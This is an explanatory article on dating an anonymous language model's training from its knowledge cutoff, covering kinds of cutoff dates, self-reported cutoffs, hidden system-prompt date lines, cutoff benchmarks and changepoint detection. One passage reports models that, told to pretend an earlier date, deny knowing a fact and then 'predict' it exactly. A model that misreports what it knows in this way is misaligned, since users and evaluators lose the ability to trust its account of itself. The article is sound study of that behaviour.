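# Dating an anonymous language model's training from its knowledge cutoff

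## What does a knowledge cutoff say about when a model was trained?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text. If its developer stops gathering that text in March, it will contain no reports of what happened in June. The date after which a model has little or no knowledge of events is its knowledge cutoff. Developers often publish this date so that users know when to look for a newer source. The cutoff is also evidence of when the model was trained. When a model appears with no name attached, as a leaked file or behind an anonymous web service, its knowledge of recent events is one of the few clues to its training date.

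Here, a model knows about an event if it answers questions about it correctly and consistently without a search engine or supplied document. Many chat services search the web before they answer, and what they find is not evidence of when the model was trained.

### From collected text to released model

Developers first collect data by running crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) and adding public archives, private collections, computer code and other material. They then filter the result for quality and remove duplicates. Collection takes place over a range of dates. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European Union law, dates the company's own web crawling to between about March 2013 and May 2026.

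Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer runs the collected text through the model in batches, adjusting the model's weights after each batch so that its predictions come a little closer to the real text. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. During pretraining, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in development. The pretrained model from which later versions descend is called the base model. Developers seldom publish the dates when pretraining started or ended.

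Some models then go through continued pretraining, which is further training on more text, often newer text. This is the obvious way to update an old model, but it can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which the new material damages what the model had already learned. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which dates models by quizzing them on news events, cites this risk as a reason why major updates are rare and why most models keep the cutoff they had at release.

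Post-training covers the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets to acquire language, then used "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. The material for this stage is often recent. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists samples of professional work that it commissioned from specialists, along with text that its earlier models generated. Such text can be only weeks old when training ends and still contain nothing about recent events. For example, a model learns nothing about the events of July 2026 from an algebra problem written that month.

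Release is the last step, and it sometimes comes very soon after the final checkpoint. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists a release date of 15 October 2025 for a model version whose identifier contains the date 1 October.

### Four dates that share a name

People use "cutoff" for at least four different dates, and a mix-up between them can shift an estimate by half a year.

The reported cutoff is the date the developer publishes as the end of the model's knowledge. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when a user asks, and it can be badly wrong. Pęzik and colleagues got November 2023 from xAI's Grok-4, a year before the date xAI declares. The effective cutoff is the date at which the model's knowledge, as measured for a given source, subject or test, ends or best matches the source material. One model can have several effective cutoffs. *Tracing knowledge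 cutoffs* (2025), an article from the research institute Ai2, explains that they are often older than the claimed date because even a recent web crawl contains outdated pages. The training data cutoff is the date of the latest text used in training.

Anthropic is unusual in publishing two of these dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* defines the earlier date as the one "through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable" and the later one as the broader range of data used. So the model received some text from the five months in between, but Anthropic does not claim that its knowledge of them is reliable. Anthropic does not explain the gap for this model. It probably exists partly because people keep writing about an event for months, so a dataset closed in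 July holds far more about January than about June. It may also exist partly because the newest text was of the algebra-problem kind.

An independent measurement agrees with the earlier date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Haiku 4.5 on 200 four-option questions for each calendar month, all about financial facts first made public that month. The model scored 37.0% on January 2025 and 27.2% on February, where guessing would give 25%. The signal is faint. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled questions, some resamples gave no date, and the middle 90% of the dates from the rest ranged from July 2024 to April 2025. Even April is three months before July, so the last stretch of training data left almost no trace on this test.

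Anthropic uses "knowledge cutoff" for both dates. A comparison table on its Haiku page lists February 2025 under that heading, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, uses the same term and lists July 2025. Researchers also have to choose between the two dates. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic gives January 2025 as the model's reliable date. July was the right choice for their purpose, because they wanted research papers that no tested model could have seen and so needed the latest possible date of any training data. Someone asking whether the model can be trusted on the events of spring 2025 would need the January date.

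There is also no standard correction from one date to the other, because the gap varies by model. The two dates are one month apart for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (October and November 2024) and six months apart for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both, and *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both.

### What knowledge proves and ignorance does not

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel. Nobody could have deduced this from earlier text, so if a model reliably names Thompson as the victim, some of its training text dates from that day or later, and its training cannot have finished before then.

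This works only if the event was unpredictable. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, checked them by hand and kept only 1,713. One of the rejected questions was about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which a model trained in 2015 could give. Scheduled elections, product launches announced well ahead and the end of a fixed term of office are unsuitable for the same reason. The model must also answer reliably, and one correct reply is not enough to show this, because guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. The investigator also needs the date the fact first became public, which is not always the date of the best-known report. Li and colleagues concede that some of their financial facts may have circulated in professional channels before the month they assigned them to.

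A model that shows no knowledge of Brian Thompson may still have been in training in December 2024 or later. The developer may have stopped crawling the web months before training finished, or filtering may have removed the reports. The last months of training may have consisted of mathematics and code. The model may also be too small to retain much. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2, and the larger version of Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) averaged 1.11 on the earliest stretch of events, while the smallest version tested (4 billion) averaged only 0.36 on events before its cutoff. Or the model may have the knowledge, but post-training has taught it to decline questions about anything after a declared date. Haiku 4.5 scored near chance from February 2025 onward, but this doesn't prove that its training stopped in February, since Anthropic says the data run to July.

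Historians reason the same way about undated manuscripts. A chronicle that describes a coronation of 1154 cannot have reached its present form before 1154, so the coronation is its *terminus post quem*, the "limit after which". If the chronicle doesn't mention a famous battle of 1170, that is at best weak evidence that it was written before the battle, since the author may not have heard of it or may not have cared. A scribe can also add one page to a book that is otherwise two centuries old, and the latest event in the book then dates only that page. Similarly, somebody can train an old model for an afternoon on last week's news. The resulting weights are newer than that news, although nearly all of the training behind them is years older. The latest event a model knows about therefore gives the earliest date its training could have ended, but doesn't limit when training began.

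Historians call the latest possible date for a manuscript its *terminus ante quem*, or "limit before which", and might take it from the first library catalogue that lists the manuscript. The equivalent for a model is the date its weights first appeared, since the weights people downloaded must already have been complete. Pęzik and colleagues treat the release date as a hard upper bound for models with downloadable weights. They consider it less reliable for models that outsiders can reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can replace the weights and keep the name. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 and 23 October 2026, more than three months after its release on 9 July, and warn that a developer may update a model without changing its name. Without some assurance that the version is fixed, the safe upper bound for the model they tested is October.

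### An interval with invented dates

Write *E* for the latest unpredictable event that a model reliably knows, *D* for the day on which somebody collected or wrote the text that conveyed it, *T* for the day on which training ended, and *R* for the first appearance of the weights. These can only come in one order:

*E* ≤ *D* ≤ *T* ≤ *R*

The investigator sees *E* and *R* and wants *T*. Suppose an unnamed file of weights appears on a download site on 6 October 2025. The model gives correct details of a ferry collision on 12 March 2025, does equally well on other events up to that day, and knows of nothing later. The full history, most of it hidden from the investigator, might look like this:

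| Invented date | What happened | Can the investigator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 (*E*) | Two ferries collide | Yes |
| 2 April 2025 (*D*) | A crawler saves a news report of the collision | No |
| 10 September 2025 (*T*) | The developer finishes post-training | No |
| 6 October 2025 (*R*) | The weights appear online | Yes |

The investigator can state with confidence that training ended between 12 March and 6 October 2025, an interval of 208 days. That interval consists of three gaps: 21 days from the event to the collected text, 161 days from the text to the end of training, and 26 days from the end of training to the leak of the weights. The investigator can see only the total, which would be the same if the developer had finished in April and left the model unreleased all summer, or had trained it until the night before the leak.

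In this example, training ended about five months after the spring date suggested by the model's lack of knowledge of April and later events. The investigator can use the collision to estimate where the news in the training data stops, which helps when comparing the file with known models. But most of the interval between that point and the end of training is time the developer spends after collecting the data, and the model's knowledge of events contains no record of that time.

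Better evidence can narrow the interval from either end. If the model reliably answers questions about a more recent event, the lower limit would move later, and an earlier copy of the same file would move the upper limit earlier. Finding more events that the model can't answer questions about would move neither limit.

### How long after the cutoff do models appear?

Published dates show roughly how long the interval usually is. The table lists the time from the month of the reported cutoff to the month of release. Many cutoffs are given only to the month, so a figure can be off by several weeks.

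| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Months between | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 | Anthropic; Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 8 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 5 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 | Anthropic |
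| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 6 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 5 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 4 | Li and colleagues |

The gap between cutoff and release ranges from three to eight months, with a median of five. On this pattern, an anonymous model whose knowledge ends in March 2025 probably came out between June and November of that year. This is a guess based on eight models from three developers, and the actual release could fall outside that range. The pattern can fail when a developer builds several releases on the same data. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 have identical cutoffs on Anthropic's list (January 2025 for reliable knowledge, March 2025 for training data), but their identifiers carry dates in May and August 2025, so the cutoff can't distinguish them. The pattern can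 also fail when a model's knowledge ends earlier in some domains than in others. According to Li and colleagues, Google warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains stops in January 2025, twenty months before its release.

The gap between cutoff and release also depends on which cutoff is used. For Haiku 4.5, it is three months rather than eight when measured from the training data cutoff. Some developers also err on the side of reporting an early cutoff. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on financial facts did not reach its floor until June 2026, four months after the reported cutoff and about one month before release.

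GPT-6 Astra has the fullest set of public dates. OpenAI reports a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and its web crawl ran to about May. In the test by Li and colleagues, the model's accuracy reached its floor in June. OpenAI's EU filing gives 6 August as the latest date for any training data. That date should cover post-training, because the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires such filings to include data from every stage. The model went on the EU market on 3 September, so if the August data went into the released weights, training ended in the 28 days between those dates. The gap was longer for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists a web crawl to December 2025, a latest data date of February 2026 and a market date of 23 April, which leaves roughly two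 to three months. An outsider relying only on Astra's knowledge of financial news would have placed the end of its training within a window of three or four months, with no way to tell that it fell in the last month.

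## Can a model be asked for its own cutoff date?

Most chat models will name a month when a user asks for their knowledge cutoff, but the weights hold no record of when the training text ended. The model answers this question as it answers any other, by predicting likely text. The date may come from instructions the user can't see, from examples in post-training, or from things people wrote about older models, none of which is a measurement of the model's data.

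### Dates in hidden instructions

A system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer or operator puts before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. Downloadable models come with a chat template, a script that formats each conversation as the model expects and can add fixed text. OpenAI's (2025) format guide for its downloadable gpt-oss models shows a standard opening message with lines for the knowledge cutoff (June 2024) and the current date. If a gpt-oss model answers "June 2024", it may just be repeating the line in that message.

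The cutoff line in the system prompt can also be wrong. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and cited a system prompt that OpenAI adds even when programmers supply their own. The documentation lists 31 August 2025, fourteen months later. Another participant reproduced the answer. June 2024 is also the cutoff date for gpt-oss, so the line may be left over from an older model.

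In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf confirms that the company appends a sentence stating the knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini. According to the reply, without this sentence the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge" and makes more mistakes about the past year.

### How far off are the answers?

Pęzik and colleagues asked the models in their benchmark for their cutoffs and set the answers beside the developers' dates. Here are four of them:

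| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Reported cutoff | Self-report too early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | September 2021 | June 2024 | 33 months |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | October 2023 | November 2024 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | April 2024 | January 2025 | 9 months |
| Command A (Cohere) | June 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 1 month at most |

The table uses June 2024 as OpenAI's date for gpt-oss-120b, although Pęzik and colleagues list July, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024 and the company's model page, *gpt oss 120b*, gives 1 June. For Grok-4, Pęzik and colleagues give the self-reported date as October 2023 in their table but November in their text. The reported date of November 2024 is better supported, since it also appears in Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, the documentation of a cloud company that resells the model.

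When models get their cutoff date wrong, they nearly always give one that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues found a developer's stated cutoff for 23 models. Seventeen models gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. We would expect this if models learn their dates from text about their predecessors, because the web can't contain much discussion of a model that doesn't exist yet.

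The months given also suggest that some models learned their answers from the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o's reported cutoff is October 2023, and five models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI gave the same month as theirs. OpenAI reports September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and both gpt-oss models and another developer's OpenChat 3.5 gave that month. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, and some developers train on other models' output, so later models could have picked up these dates either way. Nobody has traced the individual answers to their source, but the matches would otherwise be an odd coincidence.

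Post-training can change the cutoff date a model gives without changing when its knowledge of the news ends. Mistral Medium 3 and Medium 3.1 have the same effective cutoffs in the benchmark, with the last drop in July 2024, but Medium 3 gave its cutoff as December 2023 and Medium 3.1 gave November 2024. Three DeepSeek models whose measured knowledge also ends in July 2024 gave September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024.

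A correct self-report is probably also copied from a published date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023, which matches OpenAI's documentation. They also warn that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and a model that has only learned the published date will repeat that error.

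### Asking about one fact at a time

A model that can't date its training might still be able to tell whether it knows a given fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates and month-end share prices. In one version of each question, the model picked a value. In another, every value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing.

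OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that a simple strategy, such as repeating last month's figure, could not get right (chance was about 27%). Yet it chose "I know this value" for only 38% of the full set. It was often right even when it said it did not know the value. Among those facts, it got 75% right for the period its knowledge covers, against 33% for later facts. Smaller models instead claimed to know more than they did. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose the "know" option for 71% of facts and was right on 36%.

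An investigator who asks "Do you know what happened in March?" and trusts a yes or no reply could place the cutoff too early or too late. It is better to ask what happened in March and check the answer.

### Telling a model that it is 2020

An operator can also put an earlier date into the instructions, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each figure, then repeated the request with an instruction to assume that the date was the end of the month before. The instruction cut the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For example, with the date set to 31 December 2020, GPT-5's answer denied any knowledge of Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "predicted" it to the cent, at $55.51.

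Stronger instructions can change the answers themselves, at least for some kinds of question. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models that their memory ended on 31 December of a chosen year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later. They tried this on three sets of questions:

- Direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.
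- Words that had acquired new meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70.0%, but this is a lenient score, since an answer counted if it moved at all closer to the old meaning relative to the new one.
- Questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. A model with no knowledge after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know that the pandemic would delay them to 2021. Here the models succeeded only about 19.2% of the time.

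The 82.5% seems to conflict with GPT-5's undiminished accuracy on share prices. The results probably differ because a question about the president has an older answer that the model can switch to. A question about Intel's closing price in January 2021 has no older answer, so a model told to predict the price can only guess or give the real number.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 managed between 12% and 20%. It doesn't follow that any model improves if told to think aloud. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added "Let's think step by step" to the cutoff instruction, and GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the written steps bring up the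 very facts the model is supposed to ignore. (Their baseline is higher than GPT-4o's score in the earlier study, but they used a different selection of questions and a stricter score, so the two aren't comparable.)

Asai and colleagues got better results by having the model first restate its cutoff in a sentence, then recall relevant facts along with their years. This combined prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 66.4%. They also built a test from 900 historical events that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly with no cutoff instruction. They gave the model a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years before, and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The model correctly answered no 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the combined prompt. Even with the combined prompt, it confirmed about one event in ten that it should have denied. Because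 it could date all the events without a cutoff instruction, it must have known about them throughout the test.

A hidden instruction can make a recent model look old to someone who asks only direct questions. But it hides the model's more recent knowledge poorly, and questions that depend on an event after the claimed cutoff without naming it are a good way to reveal that knowledge.

### Old answers from models that know better

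A model can seem out of date without being told to. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct address of most places in the country. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which province various wards (the smallest administrative units) belong to, using wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name. Twenty models got at least half of these right when the question mentioned the reorganization, which was the paper's threshold for knowing about the reform.

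When asked the same question without such a hint, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Most gave the old province instead, although some Claude models often named both. When Phan and Nguyen put "as of" and a recent month in front of the question, six of the 20 models got every ward right. An investigator who had asked only the plain question would have concluded that most of these models finished training before the reform.

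Some models seem to give the old province because the plain question names a district that no longer exists, which arguably means the user wants the old one. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' post-reform names and left out the district, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. But a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform. Phan and Nguyen suggest that older text about the provinces may outweigh the new, but they didn't examine any training data.

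Giving a model today's date usually worked better in the question than in the system prompt. With reasoning switched off and the date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still answered from the old map alone for 68% to 100% of wards. Hidden text can also make a model seem more up to date. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B gave the new province alone for 55% of wards with its standard chat template, which states a cutoff and the current date, and for 9% without those lines.

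This trap concerns facts that replace older ones. The killing of Brian Thompson did not replace an earlier fact, so a model asked about it has no outdated answer to give. That is a good reason to build a dating test mainly from one-off events and to put the date in the question.

### Questioning an anonymous model

An investigator should still ask for the cutoff and record the exact answer, but should not use it to estimate when the training data end. If a model with knowledge of 2026 answers October 2023, the date may come from copied text or from training on another model's output. If the answer changes between two versions, the model may have had new post-training.

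An investigator who has downloaded the weights can delete the date lines from the chat template, ask for the cutoff again, and then try several false dates. If the answer changes to follow the inserted date, it came from the template. If it stays the same after the date lines are removed, it came from training, though it may still be wrong.

When a model is accessed through a web service, the operator may be adding text to the prompt that the investigator can't remove. Asking the model for today's date can reveal this. A model has no clock, so if it repeatedly gets the date right, something outside the weights is supplying it. Phan and Nguyen asked GPT-5.5 for the date through a reseller and got the correct answer in all seven attempts, so they couldn't assume the model lacked the date when their questions omitted it. Web search also has to be off, and a question about yesterday's news will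 usually show whether it is.

The remaining step is to ask about events directly, without giving away the answer. MiniMax-M3, which failed the test for knowing the Vietnamese reform, rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned a reorganization, probably by guessing a plausible neighbouring province. It stayed below 10% when the question gave only a date. But adding a date led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to say that wards had moved when the reform hadn't touched them, which lowered their scores on those questions by about 20 percentage points. A test that relies on changed facts therefore also needs unchanged ones, to separate models that know what changed from models that only guess that something did.

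## How do questions about dated events reveal a cutoff?

An outsider can measure when a model's knowledge ends using only its answers to questions. The outsider writes questions about hundreds of events spread over several years, asks them one at a time, scores the answers, and plots the scores by event date. If the training text stops covering the news in some month, scores will be high before that month and near zero after it. The date when scores drop is the model's effective cutoff for that set of questions.

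Developers often don't publish a model's cutoff date. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents look for recent changes when they need to, covers models from eight developers, four of which report no cutoff.

### Choosing events and writing questions

The events need to be close together in time, because a test with one event per quarter can't place a drop in accuracy more finely than a quarter. LLMLagBench has about seven questions for every week from January 2021 to October 2025. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped them by topic within each day, and selected stories carried by an average of ten outlets. Wide coverage helps because a model may well not have learned about an event that one local paper mentioned once. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted candidate questions from these stories, and about one in five, 1,713 in total, passed a manual check.

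All eleven outlets are British or American, and the four British ones supplied 65% of the final questions. The test therefore measures an effective cutoff for English-language news. A model trained mainly on Chinese text could answer questions about later events that the test doesn't cover. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions for other countries, starting with Poland.

They keep the questions private so that the answers don't leak into the training data of future models, but they have published examples of what they accepted and rejected. The verdicts below are theirs. They explain the rejections only in general terms, so the specific reasons given here are likely ones.

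| Question (shortened) | Verdict | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| On what date did the actor Adan Canto die? | Accepted | Nobody could have predicted it |
| What was the final score when Andy Murray played Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open? | Accepted | Many scores were possible |
| What was Arthur Conan Doyle doing, according to the 1921 census? | Accepted | The census became public only in January 2022 |
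| On what date did Rosh Hashanah begin in 2022? | Rejected | The calendar gives the answer |
| Which horse won the 2021 Grand National? | Rejected | The question came from a story published a year after the race |
| What role did Volodymyr Zelensky voice in the Ukrainian *Paddington* film? | Rejected | The role came before his presidency, not in 2022 |
| On what date did Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral take place? | Rejected | It was a scheduled event |

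Rejecting the question about the Queen's funeral seems too strict. She died on 8 September 2022 and the funeral took place eleven days later, so no text from before September could have contained its date. But being too strict only loses a usable question, while a question with a predictable answer can make a model look newer than it is.

The Conan Doyle and Zelensky questions both came from news stories of early 2022 about something that had happened years before. The Conan Doyle detail (he seems to have been holding a séance) was new to the public in 2022, but Zelensky's role had been public knowledge for years. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) points out that a news article's publication date isn't the date of everything in it, since articles also discuss history and future events. A question writer who copies the date from the top of the article will therefore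 misdate some of the questions.

Match results are tricky because a model can guess them. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of the 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model with no information about the match has an even chance of naming the winner. Asking for the score, as in the Murray question, mostly fixes this. Deaths also work well if the question asks for the date, which is hard to guess, and not just whether the person is dead. *BlindToChange* draws on 2,078 deaths, so there are plenty to ask about.

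### Asking and scoring

Each question should go to the model in a new conversation, as Li and colleagues do in their financial test. Otherwise one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, after a question about who spoke at an actor's funeral, a later question can't test whether the model knows that he died. A model that has just declined ten questions may also decline the next one because it declined the others.

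LLMLagBench prompts the model to answer concisely without speculating, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 compares the reply with a reference answer and gives 2 points if the reply contains all the core ideas of the reference, 1 if it contains some, and 0 if it contains none. For a question about the killing in New York in December 2024, "Brian Thompson, chief executive of UnitedHealthcare" would earn 2 points, and "a health insurance executive" might earn 1.

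To check the scores given by the language model judge, two people also scored the answers to 500 questions. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they would agree on half the answers by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.81 means they agreed on about 90%. That is good agreement, but it may be slightly lower on new answers because the researchers adjusted the judge's settings to maximize these same figures.

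The judge's remaining mistakes can produce high scores after the cutoff. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. A model whose knowledge ends earlier, asked for the date of his death, might reply that he is still alive, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that the judge may accept this because it sounds reasonable. They find a few full marks for events after models' obvious cutoffs. The method therefore relies on a lasting change in the average score rather than the latest event with a correct answer.

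### Locating the drop

The monthly average is noisy. With about 30 questions a month, the average for xAI's Grok-4 moves between 1.36 and 1.96 even in years on which it generally scores well. LLMLagBench separates this variation from a real shift with a changepoint algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT for long series such as genetic and financial data.

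PELT cuts the series of scores into segments so as to minimize a total cost. For a shift in the average, the usual cost is

total cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + *β* × *m*

where the sum runs over all the scores, *m* is the number of changepoints, and *β* is a penalty that the user chooses. The first part measures how badly a set of flat lines fits the scores. Adding a changepoint never makes this part larger, so without a penalty the algorithm could put every score in its own segment and fit the data perfectly. The penalty means that a changepoint has to improve the fit by more than *β* to be worth adding.

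Grok-4's monthly averages, which Pęzik and colleagues publish on the benchmark's leaderboard, make a convenient small series:

| Sep 2024 | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan 2025 | Feb | Mar | Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With no changepoint, a single line at the overall average of 0.73 has to fit all eight months, and the squared errors add up to 3.81.

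With one changepoint between December and January, the average is 1.39 before it and 0.075 after it. The squared errors for the first four months are (1.60 − 1.39)² + (1.71 − 1.39)² + (1.25 − 1.39)² + (1.00 − 1.39)², which comes to 0.318. The last four months add 0.035, for a total of 0.353. This is the lowest total for any single changepoint. The next lowest is 0.84, with the changepoint between November and December.

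A second changepoint between October and November cuts the error to 0.07, because November and December then get a line of their own at 1.125. A third brings it down only to 0.04. The table adds three different penalties to these errors:

| Changepoints | New segments start in | Squared error | Cost if *β* = 0.1 | Cost if *β* = 0.5 | Cost if *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.81 | **3.81** |
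| 1 | Jan | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.85** | 4.35 |
| 2 | Nov, Jan | 0.07 | **0.27** | 1.07 | 8.07 |
| 3 | Nov, Jan, Feb | 0.04 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 12.04 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. The penalty determines whether the same eight numbers give two drops, one drop or none. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) describes this as a general property: noise is detected as changepoints if the penalty is too small, and only the biggest changes, or none, are detected if it is too large.

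In the real benchmark, PELT runs on individual question scores rather than monthly averages. It finds two changepoints for Grok-4, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, the same pattern as in the small-penalty column. Pęzik and colleagues don't give the penalty they used. They call the drops "statistically significant", but minimizing a penalized cost isn't a significance test, because it doesn't estimate how often noise alone would produce such a drop. A careful investigator would choose the penalty using models with known cutoffs and keep it fixed when testing the anonymous one.

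Trying every possible set of cuts is hopeless for a long series. Eight scores allow 128 segmentations, and every further score doubles the number. PELT instead works from left to right. Write *F*(*s*) for the lowest cost of the first *s* scores, and *C*(*t*+1…*s*) for the squared error of a single segment running from score *t*+1 to score *s*. The last segment has to start somewhere, so

*F*(*s*) = the minimum over all *t* < *s* of [ *F*(*t*) + *C*(*t*+1…*s*) + *β* ]

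with *F*(0) set to −*β*, so that the first segment carries no penalty. Each new score reuses the best answers for the shorter series.

The algorithm is called "pruned" because it discards cut positions that can no longer be the best. If *F*(*t*) + *C*(*t*+1…*s*) is at least as large as *F*(*s*), then *t* can never again be the best place for the most recent cut, and the algorithm stops considering it. In the example with *β* = 0.5, the option with the lowest total up to January is a cut between December and January, with *F*(5) = 0.82. With no cut, the squared error is 1.39, and −0.5 + 1.39 = 0.89, which is larger. The algorithm therefore permanently drops the no-cut option after processing the January score. Killick and colleagues prove that this pruning never changes the final answer.

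The method's main advantage here is that the user doesn't have to say in advance how many drops to look for. Its speed hardly matters, because a laptop could process all 1,713 scores without any pruning. Pęzik and colleagues describe CutoffBench, another public benchmark for dating models, as testing models on sports and financial data, marking each answer right or wrong, and looking for only one point where the score crosses a threshold.

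### Clear results

Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models, from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights to Moonshot's Kimi K2 with a trillion. The models' average scores over the whole period ranged from 0.04 to 1.41. PELT found a single drop in the scores of 12 models, two or more drops in 22, and no drop in the remaining model. The 22 models may have had more than one drop because their training data came in several stages.

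Grok-4 is their main example of a clear boundary. It has two changepoints, but they are only six weeks apart, so it makes sense to read them as one decline. The average falls from 1.67 before November 2024 to almost zero from February 2025, which fits xAI's reported cutoff of November 2024.

Some other models' scores fall even more steeply. GPT-4o averages 0.97 on events from October 2023, its reported cutoff, then 0.07 on those from November and almost exactly zero after that. Gemini 3 Pro, whose cutoff Google gives as January 2025, drops from 1.57 on events from November 2024 to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January.

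A fall in the scores could also mean that the questions got harder. The easiest check is to compare models on the same questions. Grok-4 averages 1.68 on the November 2023 questions that GPT-4o fails, so they are not unusually hard. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) makes the same check with forecasting questions and adds a human comparison. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, where lower is better. GPT-5.1 gets abruptly worse at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 does at its cutoff in January 2025. The models' average score worsens from 0.11 before the cutoff to 0.24 after it. Human forecasters on the website Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets of questions, so the sets were about equally hard for them.

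### When the drop and the reported date disagree

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, PELT finds a single drop in September 2023. OpenAI reports a cutoff of June 2024, nine months later.

This doesn't show that OpenAI's date is wrong. The model scores only 0.72 before the drop, less than half of Grok-4's level, and its scores fall gradually, with yearly averages of 0.75, 0.79, 0.46, 0.24 and 0.11 from 2021 to 2025. PELT fits flat lines, so it has to place a step somewhere along a gradual decline. The leaderboard puts this step in August 2023 instead of September. The training data may explain the decline, because OpenAI describes them as text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. A model trained on little news would have seen very little about the last few months before its cutoff, because not much had been written about them yet.

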